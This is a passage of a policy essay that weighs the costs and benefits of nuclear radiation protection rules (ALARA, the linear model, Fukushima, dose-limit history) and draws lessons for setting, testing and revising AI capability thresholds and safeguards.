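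ALARA also came too late to have started the rise. The trend began to turn in the late 1960s, but American regulators adopted their first "as low as practicable" rule, the forerunner of ALARA, only in December 1970. There are several other possible causes.

| Possible cause | How it raises costs | Would ending ALARA remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dose rules | More shielding and monitoring, slower repairs | Partly, because the dose limits remain |
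| Reactor-accident rules | Containment buildings, backup power and cooling | No |
| Licensing delay | Interest on money already spent | Only where the dispute is about doses |
| Construction management | Idle crews, rework, late design changes | No |
| Public fear | Lawsuits, cancelled plants, longer evacuations | Uncertain |

Fear is the hardest of these to attribute to the linear model. The model may have contributed to it by implying that every dose carries some risk, but people also fear reactors because of accidents and their association with nuclear weapons.

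### What radiation controls cost per year of life

The best-known comparison of safety spending, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995), collected published economic analyses of 587 measures used or considered in the United States and converted each result to net cost per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control, a category that included radiation.

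According to Tengs's report for the think tank NCPA, controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved. That is at least $28 million per life, about three times the $9 million that the NRC now uses, and adjusting for inflation widens the gap. The measure looks extravagant by American standards, although it might have passed a British test that allowed costs far out of proportion to benefits. Like the NRC's price per person-rem, such figures usually depend on the linear model.

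In a second study, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham looked at 185 of the measures and concluded that the country could save another 60,200 lives a year by moving money from the least efficient to the most efficient. Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder". Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, reexamined the original analyses and found that much of this money did not exist.

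Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the first study were toxin controls, and no agency had implemented any of the nine. Regulators had never proposed the most expensive one, a chloroform control estimated to cost $99 billion per year of life saved. Of the 90 environmental measures in the second study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11. Tengs replied that some companies might have adopted such controls voluntarily, but a company is unlikely to spend tens of millions of dollars per year of life saved when no rule requires it.

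Heinzerling's finding shows that the medians are a poor guide to what society actually paid, because they describe the options analysts studied, including many that regulators rejected as too expensive. Even in the second study, only about 5 percent of the additional lives saved came from toxin control. More than half came from medicine, where the country was neglecting cheap treatments. The wide variation in cost is still a good reason to compare measures before adopting them.

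### Why American reactors became expensive

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. The first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs studied, so the switch to more complicated reactors does not fully explain the increase.

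To find the causes, they divided the cost of one design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. An official explanation from 1988 cited new safety rules, design changes during construction, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. Radiation rules are among these causes, but nobody has isolated their effect.

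Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on the site. Safety rules probably account for more than that, because design changes also had safety aims. One new design that uses natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency needed a steel shell five times thicker.

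Poor management contributed too. Between 1976 and 1987, workers installed 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour, although the building's design had not changed. Surveys at the time found that craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. They spent more than a quarter of that lost time waiting for materials and tools.

This is the most detailed evidence on the question, and it gives little support to the claim that low-dose rules made reactors unaffordable. A containment building mainly holds in radioactive material after an accident. It would be needed even if everyone agreed that 10 mSv was harmless, because a large release could expose people to far more than that. But the building's direct cost is only 3 to 4 percent of the total, so the shares found there may not apply to the rest of a plant.

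Comparing countries is another way to look for causes. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and the paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the same name singles out South Korea, where costs fell continuously and one utility designs, builds and runs every plant.

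If that is right, it weakens the case against both the linear model and nuclear power. Most countries with reactors adopted the ICRP's linear assumption and its principle of optimisation, so these alone cannot explain why the United States did so much worse. How American regulators applied them might be part of the reason.

*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) disputes the study's data and its conclusion. Of the seven countries, only South Korea shows a clear decline in construction costs in the modern era, and those figures come from the country's nuclear utility and were not independently audited. The French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs.

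Their most important objection is that Lovering and colleagues used *overnight costs*, which exclude interest, as if a plant could be built in one night. Suppose a company spends an amount *C* evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*. By the time the plant opens, it has cost

*C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)*

With an overnight cost *C* of $5 billion and interest at 10 percent, a plant that takes 5 years to build costs about $6.5 billion, and one that takes 10 years costs about $8.6 billion. A delay from a licensing dispute or an idle crew can therefore add about $2 billion that the overnight cost excludes, even if the plant itself is unchanged.

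Both sides accept that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules and longer construction. But Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of the cancelled American projects were abandoned before the accident, as growth in electricity demand became less predictable. Utilities were giving up on reactors for commercial reasons, so some of the coal that critics blame on radiation rules would have been burned anyway.

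### The Fukushima evacuation

Deaths after the Fukushima accident are better documented than the lost reactors. Japanese municipalities certify "disaster-related deaths", which are caused by the strain of a disaster, such as interrupted medical care, rather than directly by the earthquake or tsunami. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) gives the official count of these deaths to the end of 2025 as 3,810. Of these, 2,350 were in Fukushima Prefecture, including 2,112 people over 65.

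Some of those people would have died even without the nuclear accident, because the tsunami also destroyed homes and hospitals. The nearby prefectures of Iwate and Miyagi had 472 and 932 disaster-related deaths, in each case about one for every ten people the disaster killed directly. The disaster killed about 1,600 people directly in Fukushima, so at the same ratio it would have had about 160 related deaths without the accident. The nuclear accident and the response to it may explain the remaining 2,200 or so. This estimate is rough, partly because municipalities may certify deaths differently. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) reports problems with the certification system.

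Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026) puts the number of evacuees at about 160,000 in May 2012, including people who chose to leave areas outside the official zones, some because they feared radiation. Many never returned. Eleven municipalities that were once evacuated now have about 18,000 residents, a fifth of their former population, according to the Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan’s Fukushima lure new residents* (2026).

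To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the evacuation would have had to reduce the average evacuee's radiation dose by about 24 rem (240 mSv). This assumes 2,200 deaths from the evacuation, 160,000 evacuees, and the NRC's risk of 0.00058 fatal cancers per rem, which together imply a total of about 3.8 million person-rem. Japan's criterion for evacuating areas beyond the initial zone was a projected dose of 20 mSv in a year. A resident would have taken 12 years to receive 240 mSv at that rate, and radiation levels were falling. Parts of the towns nearest the plant were much more contaminated, so the comparison could be different there.

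Counting years of life lost instead of deaths makes the evacuation look better. If each frail person who died lost 5 years and each cancer victim would have lost 15, the break-even dose falls by two-thirds, to about 80 mSv. This calculation still leaves out the lost homes, jobs and communities.

*J-value assessment of relocation measures* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) gives a more complete analysis. The *J-value* is the amount spent on a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend, given how much longer the measure lets people live and how people generally trade income against length of life. A value above 1 means the measure costs too much. The paper found that, by this measure, the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima was not justified. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, relocation was justified for only 9 to 22 percent of the 335,000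 people who were eventually moved.

They reached this result with the linear model, so the model did not require relocation on that scale. A government that applied it consistently, weighing the predicted cancers against the harm of moving, would have let most people go home. The mistake was to treat any dose above a criterion as intolerable without considering the harm that avoiding it would do.

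The evacuation order in the first days should be judged separately from later decisions about when people could return, which were based on much better data. When the government ordered people to leave, nobody knew how much more radioactive material the reactors would release. The order may have been sensible given what was known, even if it turned out badly. A threshold model would not have changed it, because the feared doses were high.

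The way officials moved people also mattered. Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma and found that their mortality after evacuation was about 2.7 times as high as before. The increase varied considerably between homes, and care during the move seems to have affected it. Some patients would have been safer sheltering indoors until staff could arrange proper transport.

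### Japan's shutdown and Germany's phase-out

After the accident, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised the price of electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used regional price differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of the population. Scaled up to the whole country, that would be about 4,600.

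The scaled figure assumes that other places responded as the cities did, and each step from price to heating to death is somewhat uncertain. The estimate, however, excludes deaths from additional air pollution. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found a related effect in summer, when official campaigns to save electricity led people to use less air conditioning and more of them died on very hot days.

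Germany closed almost half its nuclear capacity in 2011 and the rest by 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data to predict how each power plant would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. A 2019 version of the study estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, including the harm from some 1,100 additional deaths from air pollution. The 2022 published version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, which still far exceeds reasonable estimates of the accident risk and waste costs that Germany avoided.

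These estimates also rely on a dose-response curve. Researchers convert a small increase in soot into deaths by assuming that risk is roughly proportional to concentration, with no safe level in the relevant range. Critics who reject the linear model for radiation but cite deaths from coal are therefore relying on the same kind of assumption. But the evidence for it is much stronger for soot, because very large studies have detected harm at the concentrations people breathe.

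Both countries show that precaution can kill more people than it saves. Their governments closed reactors because they and the public feared another accident, not because of the rules for low doses, so abolishing ALARA would not prevent similar shutdowns.

### What the NRC expects its reform to save

The estimated savings from relaxing low-dose rules are small, which suggests that these rules are not a large part of the cost of nuclear power. The NRC estimates that its 2026 proposal to drop ALARA would save industry about $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and the commission $704,000. The total savings are roughly 0.02 percent of the annual value of nuclear electricity and decommissioning work. In *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA officials, calculates that the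 industry's savings average about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licence holders.

The NRC's estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA ruined the industry. But it measures what repeal would save, which can be much less than the rule has cost. If a plant spent $50 million on extra shielding in 1985, repeal would not recover that money, although a company building a new plant could avoid spending it. The National Law Review notes that existing licence holders would not have to change their programmes, so some may keep them and save nothing. The NRC also says it could not quantify some costs and benefits.

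The Breakthrough Institute's *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards* tries to include future plants, using public cost data and experts' judgements. It estimates savings of $200 million to $40 billion on new construction through 2050, and $4 billion to $70 billion in total when existing reactors are included. Spread over 25 years, the total is $160 million to $2.8 billion a year, or about 17 to 290 times the NRC's figure for industry.

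The width of this range shows how little anyone knows about the cost of these rules. The upper end requires many new reactors, designs that take advantage of looser standards, and companies that stop doing more than the rules demand. Even then, the effect on construction would be modest. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a cost of about $11,000 per kilowatt for the recent expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. At that price, $40 billion would buy less than 4 of the 300 gigawatts of new capacity the president wants.

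The NRC's account has less detail on harms than on savings. The Environmental Protection Network points out that the draft analysis lists "increased worker exposure to ionizing radiation allowed" under benefits, describes the health effects as of unknown size but probably minimal, and never calculates them. The NRC could have estimated them, because it retains a linear model and has a price for each person-rem. The group also suspects that some of the savings would only move costs elsewhere. The EPA's limits on radiation would still apply, and if an owner cleans up a site less thoroughly, a state or federal agency may have to do more work there later.

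The NRC concluded in its press release that ALARA can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit". At doses of a few millisieverts, no feasible study could measure the benefit even if the linear model were exactly right. The commission therefore needs to show that the benefit is small compared with the cost, and its published analysis contains only half of that argument.

Clean-up standards may be a better target for reform than reactor design. Seel and Stein say that cleaning up old nuclear sites to very low doses will take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, and is unlikely to save a single life. The two federal agencies involved have long disagreed about how clean the sites should be. *Radiation Standards* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found the scientific basis for the standards inconclusive and compared the cost of cleaning soil to different levels.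 The Environmental Protection Network accepts that some sites may be cleaned too thoroughly, but would address this by setting explicit stopping points. Its reason is that removing soil also exposes workers and the public to accidents and heavy traffic.

The NRC gives the energy needs of artificial intelligence as one reason for acting urgently. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that governments are using a supposed AI race to weaken nuclear safety rules. Greater demand for electricity makes a reactor more valuable, which can justify accepting somewhat more risk, but it doesn't change how much harm a given dose does. The objection is also about fairness, because people living near a reactor would take on the additional risk while AI companies received much of the power. If the NRC cites AI's energy needs as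 a reason for looser rules, it should estimate how much sooner those rules would deliver electricity and who would benefit.

### What too little protection has cost

Critics of precaution rarely count what it achieved. According to the NRC's annual exposure reports, workers at American reactors received more than 50,000 person-rem a year in the early 1980s and have received less than 10,000 in recent years, although more reactors are now running. On the linear model, avoiding 40,000 person-rem a year prevents about 23 fatal cancers annually and is worth about $208 million at the NRC's dollar value per person-rem.

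ALARA did not cause all of the fall in doses. Plants also had fewer major repairs to make once they had finished the changes required after Three Mile Island, and shorter shutdowns reduce both doses and costs. Under a threshold model, the health benefit could be close to zero. But an account that attributes the cost of expensive shielding to ALARA should also attribute some of the avoided dose to it.

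Doctors once considered X-rays during pregnancy harmless. In the 1950s the British physician Alice Stewart interviewed mothers of children who had died of cancer and mothers of healthy children, and found that the first group had been X-rayed during pregnancy about twice as often. Many specialists reasonably doubted the finding, because a grieving mother may remember an X-ray that another mother has forgotten.

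In 1962 the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon avoided this problem by using hospital records made before any of the children fell ill. Cancer deaths were about 40 percent higher among children who had been X-rayed in the womb. Normally about 1 child in 1,300 died of cancer, so the increase amounted to about 30 extra deaths for every 100,000 pregnancies X-rayed. Research on atomic-bomb survivors has since cast doubt on the size of the risk, but doctors and patients gave up very little by avoiding unnecessary X-rays.

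American uranium miners suffered a much clearer harm. Radon builds up in underground mines, and European research had linked it to lung cancer before the Second World War. The US Public Health Service began studying miners in 1950, but there was no enforceable federal limit on their exposure until the late 1960s. Nearly six times as many of the white miners in that study died of lung cancer as expected. We can't infer the shape of the curve near zero from this case because the doses were high, but it does show the harm done while officials waited for local proof of a known danger that ordinary ventilation could have reduced.

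### The same account for AI

Regulators have only begun to impose duties on AI companies, so most figures for the cost are forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Together these add 5 to 9 percent to the system's cost. In the same year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's estimate replied that the think tank had applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI spending in general. Nobody can check either estimate yet because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

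Some technical safeguards do have measured drawbacks, such as the extra 20 percent of computation for OpenAI's closer monitoring. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a filter that Anthropic built to block dangerous requests. It added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to answer users and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3.8 million more refusals for every billion such requests. By January 2026, Anthropic had developed a version that added only about 1 percent to the computation and refused far fewer ordinary requests.

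Reactor safety became more expensive with experience, while this filter became much cheaper. Koomey and colleagues draw a distinction that may explain why. Crews build each reactor on its own site, whereas factories mass-produce solar panels and get better at it. A software filter resembles the panels because one improvement reaches every user, so a regulator should be wary of rejecting a software safeguard because its first version is expensive. Safeguards that depend on people, such as expert testing and security checks on staff, may behave more like reactors.

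Delay may turn out to cost far more than compliance. The loss from releasing a model late is not the full value of the model, because people can use the next best one in the meantime:

*cost of delay = (value of the new model − value of the best substitute) × length of the delay*

If a new model would be worth $1 billion a month to its users and the older one is worth $900 million, a three-month delay costs them $300 million, not $3 billion. The loss recurs if a better model arrives every three months, each worth $100 million a month more than the last, and the rule delays the whole series by three months. Users are then always one model behind and lose $300 million every quarter for as long as progress continues. Lang's estimate for nuclear power is large because it likewise assumes the loss of a whole series of improvements. Such an assumption needs evidence about how the rule affects later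 development as well as the first release.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored 19 days later, on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). If the models had been earning $10 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, Anthropic would have lost about $520 million in sales. If customers got nine-tenths of the value from other models, they would have lost closer to $50 million.

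Neither amount includes the longer-term effect on businesses that now know they can lose access to a model overnight. They may pay to keep a second supplier ready, or avoid building anything that depends on the newest models. American utilities faced a similar problem when safety requirements changed during construction. A predictable rule can cost less than a more lenient one that officials apply without warning.

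The benefit of the withdrawal is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done with the models during those 19 days. A regulator would need to know how many dangerous attempts the withdrawal prevented, how many of those would have succeeded, and whether the attackers waited or used another company's model. Defenders also lost access, so some software flaws may have stayed unpatched longer.

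Economists could study the sudden withdrawal of the two models much as Neidell and colleagues used Japan's sudden shutdown to measure the effects of expensive electricity. They could compare customers who relied heavily on the models with customers who did not, before June 12, during the withdrawal and after July 1. If software companies fixed fewer flaws or laboratories ran fewer analyses, the difference would give a first estimate of what the models were worth. Outside researchers would need access to Anthropic's usage records.

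The same account should include the cost of harms that better precautions would have prevented. The American government estimated the damage from NotPetya, destructive software released in 2017, at more than $10 billion. A safeguard that prevented one such attack every 50 years would be worth $200 million a year. The break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI test is a smaller example of the harm that too little precaution can cause. A published estimate of the damage would let regulators compare it with the cost of the monitoring OpenAI adopted afterwards.

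Companies can easily document what they spend on compliance and have a reason to emphasise it, while nobody can record the losses from an attack that a safeguard prevented. The costs of precaution can also be underestimated, because a person harmed by a chatbot can be identified, whereas a patient who might have benefited from an earlier discovery usually cannot. Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring companies to record the costs of each safeguard separately from the start, along with the ordinary requests it refuses and the dangerous ones it blocks. Nobody kept such records in time for nuclear power, and after fifty years researchers still cannot separate the cost of low-dose rules from a reactor's other costs.

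## Writing a threshold that can be revised in both directions

When the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued radiation standards in January 1957, it said that new science or experience could change them. Within four years it had cut the limit for workers from about 15 rem a year to an average of 5, where it has stayed. The evidence for AI thresholds will be much weaker, so regulators will probably have to revise them more often. They may have to lower a threshold if models turn out to be more dangerous than expected, or raise it if the safeguards cost a lot and prevent little harm.

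### How the dose limits moved

| Date | Recommended by | Limit for workers | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | US advisory committee | 0.1 roentgen a day | 30 rem |
| 1954 | Its successor, the NCRP | 0.3 rem a week | 15 rem |
| 1957–58 | NCRP and ICRP | Average of 5 rem a year over a career | 5 rem |
| 1990 | ICRP | Average of 2 rem a year over five years, never more than 5 in one | 2 rem |

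The 1934 figure was a *tolerance dose*, an amount that people could supposedly receive every day without injury. It was based on the dose that reddens skin and on observations of X-ray staff who seemed healthy. An international committee looked at much the same evidence that year and chose a dose twice as high. In 1954 the NCRP replaced the tolerance dose with a "maximum permissible dose". According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Linear, No-Threshold Model* (1996), the new term implied that low doses carried a risk that people might accept.

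The NCRP explained in 1958 that it had cut its radiation exposure limit by two-thirds to follow the trend of scientific opinion, not because it had evidence of damage at the earlier levels. Scientific opinion was enough to justify the cut partly because there were few nuclear plants and the change cost little.

The next cut came after the industry was established. The NRC spent the 1980s writing the ICRP's 1977 recommendations into American law and finished in 1991, a year after the ICRP had replaced them. It adopted the ICRP's lower limit for the public, which had come out in 1985, early enough to include, but declined to adopt the newer 2-rem average for workers.

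In April 2002 the NRC's staff began another revision, to match recommendations that the ICRP eventually published in 2007. In 2012 the commissioners approved work on the ICRP's newer methods of calculating dose but refused to develop a case for a lower worker limit. A public notice in 2014 drew 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that its safety benefits would justify its costs. The NRC dropped the project in December 2016, concluding that its existing rules gave adequate protection. Its 2026 proposal would let plants use the ICRP's 2007 methods of calculating dose.

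### Why the number stuck

A dose limit is hard to change because it is built into training courses, software, work procedures and decades of records. In 2012 the commissioners would not even change the unit of dose from the rem to the sievert. State regulators have to amend their own rules whenever the federal ones change. A plant that has already paid for a programme to meet the current limit also gains little from a looser one.

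Liability also discourages change. In 1995 a federal appeals court, ruling on claims from the Three Mile Island accident, held that the federal dose limits define the care a plant owes its neighbours. A company that stays below the limit therefore has a defence in court. If regulators lower the limit, people exposed under the old one may suspect they were wronged. If regulators raise it, a company that lets doses rise above the old limit has to worry that a later commission will lower it again.

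The burden of proof has blocked attempts both to lower and to raise the NRC's dose limits. By the NRC's risk estimate, lowering the limit to 2 rem would have cut the yearly risk of fatal cancer for a worker at the limit from about 1 in 340 to 1 in 860. But so few workers receive more than 2 rem that no study could have detected the improvement. The petitioners who asked the NRC in 2015 to raise the limits failed because nobody could show that low doses were harmless. When evidence can't justify changing a limit in either direction, the limit tends to stay the same until a politician intervenes, as President Trump did in 2025.

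People can also come to treat a working assumption as a fact. In a 1993 paper cited by the Institute of Medicine, H.T. Peterson traced how the postulate that any dose might carry some risk became, through a series of restatements, the assertion that all radiation exposure is unsafe. Anyone who believes that assertion will see a higher limit as permission to harm people. An AI rule should therefore state its working assumption, label it as an assumption and give the reason for choosing it.

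### Below regulatory concern

In July 1990 the NRC tried to settle which radiation doses were too small to regulate, or "below regulatory concern". Congress had told it in 1985 to set standards for exempting some radioactive waste, but the commission's general policy also covered consumer products and recycled materials. A practice could qualify if it gave no individual more than 10 millirem a year (1 millirem if it would expose very many people) and gave the whole population no more than 1,000 person-rem a year.

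The policy made economic sense. At the NRC's current price of $5,200 per person-rem, averting one person's dose of 10 millirem is worth $52, which would barely cover the cost of measuring it. But the policy applied to each practice separately. On the linear model, 1,000 person-rem a year would cause about 0.6 fatal cancers a year, so ten exempt practices at that level could cause about 6. Someone exposed to all ten at 10 millirem each would receive 100 millirem, the entire limit for a member of the public. The NRC said it would watch for overlapping exposures, but it would have had less information about them once it stopped regulating the sources.

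Opponents objected that radioactive waste could end up in ordinary landfills, and contaminated metal in household goods, without the people exposed knowing. Several states passed laws to keep regulating the waste. In 1991 the NRC suspended the policy and invited its critics to negotiate, but leading environmental groups declined. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 and let states keep regulating the disposal of any low-level waste the NRC might later exempt. The commission formally withdrew the policy in 1993.

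An exemption floor is possible. Many countries use the one the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended in 1988, which is about 1 millirem a year for an individual and 100 person-rem for a population. Both figures are a tenth of the NRC's. Without a general floor, the NRC approves exemptions case by case, which is slow and leaves companies unsure what will be exempted.

Compute thresholds already work as exemption floors for AI, since a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is exempt from most duties under California's law. A floor lets a regulator with few staff concentrate on the models that matter, and it spares small companies the paperwork. The danger, as the NRC's critics saw, is that small exempted risks can add up. If a rule exempts any model that adds less than 0.0001 expected attacks a year, 500 such models could together add nearly 0.05, nearly five times the tolerance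 in the earlier worked example. An AI floor should therefore have a cap on the total risk from exempt models, a simple register of those models, a neutral name, and a power to withdraw the exemption from any model that proves dangerous.

### One line or several

If a rule sets a single threshold, a model just below it faces no duties and a model just above it faces all of them, even though the test may be unable to tell the two apart. This gives the company a strong reason to dispute the result or test less thoroughly. Using several levels, as the NRC's proposed graded approach does, makes each error less serious. It also lets a regulator move one level without reopening the whole rule.

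However, each additional level needs its own evidence and gives lawyers something else to contest. Levels can also be based on the wrong measure. The July version of a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bases a developer's duties on its size. A developer must publish a safety framework if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must also hire an outside verifier if its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its three-year AI spending reaches $10 billion. Auditors can check these numbers easily, but a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply would have the fewest duties.

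Two capability levels are probably enough for each dangerous skill. The lower one would require more frequent tests and a notice to the regulator, and the upper one would require safeguards.

### A margin for error and time

Suppose a regulator uses a 200-point test of hacking skill and has decided that a model needs strong safeguards by the time its true score reaches a danger level *L* of 150. The company must act at some lower measured score *A* because the test has random error, with a standard deviation *σ* of 2 points, and because skilled attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did, by an amount *b* of up to 3 points. Scores also rise at a rate *g* of 1.25 points a month, both during the *t* months between tests and during the *s* = 2 months the company needs to install safeguards after a failed test.

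The worst case is a model that scores just below *A* and so passes. Its true score may already be higher by *b* plus 1.645 × *σ*, which covers 95 percent of random errors. It then improves until the next test, and goes on improving while the company installs the safeguards. To keep it below *L* throughout,

*A = L − [1.645σ + b + g × (t + s)]*

With a test every 3 months, the margin is 3.3 + 3 + 1.25 × 5, or about 12.5 points, so the company must act at a score of 137.5. If a law has already fixed *A*, rearranging the formula gives the longest safe interval between tests:

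*t = (L − A − 1.645σ − b) / g − s*

| Score that triggers safeguards | Margin | Longest interval if scores rise 1.25 points a month | Longest interval if they rise 2.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 5 | None is short enough | None is short enough |
| 140 | 10 | 1 month | None is short enough |
| 135 | 15 | 5 months | 1.5 months |
| 130 | 20 | 9 months | 3.5 months |

More testing can partly replace a larger margin. Averaging four independent runs halves the random error and, with a trigger of 140, extends the interval from 1 month to about 2.3. It doesn't reduce *b*, because all four runs share the testers' lack of skill. A larger margin also makes a company install safeguards earlier. At 1.25 points a month, a 15-point margin means installing them up to a year before the model reaches the danger level.

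In practice, scores also jump when a company finishes a new model, so testing on a fixed schedule is not enough. The company should also test before each release, before it uses a much stronger model internally, and after any large increase in training. Anthropic's first policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. That is a fair reason, but at the growth rate used here, the extra three months require a margin almost 4 points wider.

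Writing the formula into the rule, instead of the number 137.5, lets people raise or lower the trigger with little argument. The trigger rises by 2 points if researchers show that skilled users gain only 1 point over the testers, and it falls by about 6 points if growth doubles. The danger level should change only with new evidence about harm.

### Evidence named in advance

Regulators can also state beforehand what evidence would change the danger level, which makes it harder for either side to reinterpret an unwelcome result. Suppose the NRC had promised in 1991 to lower the worker limit if a large study put the entire confidence interval for cancer deaths above the bomb survivors' slope of 0.42 per gray, and to raise it if the entire interval fell below half that slope. The INWORKS interval of 0.27 to 0.77 meets neither condition, so the limit would have stayed the same under a rule everyone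 had agreed on in advance.

For AI, a rule might tighten a biology threshold if the whole interval for uplift lies above 1.5, meaning AI raises the success rate by more than half, and loosen it if the whole interval lies below 1.5. The laboratory trial of 153 novices would leave the threshold unchanged, because its pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1.5. The computer-based trial, at 2.63 to 6.87, would tighten it. The rule therefore has to specify which kind of task counts, or each side will cite the trial it prefers.

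The rule also has to specify a test that researchers can feasibly run. If AI gave no help and 6.6 percent of unaided novices succeeded, as in the laboratory trial, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of getting an interval entirely below 1.5. A promise to loosen the rule based on a trial that large would be empty. With an easier task that 40 percent complete unaided, they would need about 145 people per group. The easier task is less like a real attack, so the regulator would have to accept weaker evidence to make the trial feasible.

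A regulator that names evidence in advance may not foresee what matters. For example, a model might become dangerous through a skill that nobody listed. The rule should therefore let the regulator act on unlisted evidence if it explains why that evidence is relevant.

### Review dates and the power to amend

A review date forces officials to look at a threshold again, but they may then do nothing. The default outcome matters more than the date. If the threshold stays in place, it may last for decades, as the 5-rem limit has. If it lapses, opponents can get rid of it by delaying the review. A third option is for the threshold to change on a schedule unless the regulator publishes a reason to depart from it. For example, a compute threshold could fall sixfold each year, matching Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would have fallen to about 5 × 10^23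 and would cover many harmless models, so companies would need a quick way to get a model exempted, such as a low score on tests of dangerous skills.

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. This is much faster than passing a new law. The Commission must keep the threshold in line with the "state of the art", for which the Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware. This requirement is ambiguous because the computation used for the leading models may grow, which suggests a higher threshold, while the computation needed for a given dangerous skill shrinks, which suggests a lower one. A requirement to keep the threshold in line with danger would be clearer.

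From 2027, California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but it leaves any change to the legislature.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act let a new under secretary of commerce raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, and required the under secretary to consider an increase at least every two years. The bill's sponsors presumably wanted to keep the rules from covering small developers as computing gets cheaper. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were already below the threshold, so a power only to raise it would have let more such models fall outside the rules.

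### When companies amend their own thresholds

Companies can revise their thresholds in a day, which helps them fix a badly drawn threshold but also lets them change one that has become inconvenient. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to systems that handle model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company for weakening the standard just before it took effect.

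A month earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had also quietly dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The EU's Code of Practice has since led OpenAI to restore roughly what it had removed, and the framework it wrote for the Code includes tiers for manipulation.

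These cases suggest that a company should be able to tighten a threshold at once, but that a looser one should apply only to models whose testing begins after the company has published its reasons. The July FRONTIER Act required a justification within 30 days *after* a significant change, which would let a company relax its framework, release a model and justify the change later. Tightening and loosening should require the same standard of evidence, because a threshold that is easy to tighten and nearly impossible to loosen would have the same problem as radiation limits.

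### Who has to prove what

Suppose a model scores 142 on the hacking test, the danger level is 150, and nobody knows whether skilled attackers would get 0 or 10 more points out of it. With random error included, its true score could be anywhere from about 139 to 155, so neither the company nor the regulator can prove which side of the danger level it is on. The model therefore stays off the market if the company must prove it is below that level, but can be released if the regulator must prove it is above.

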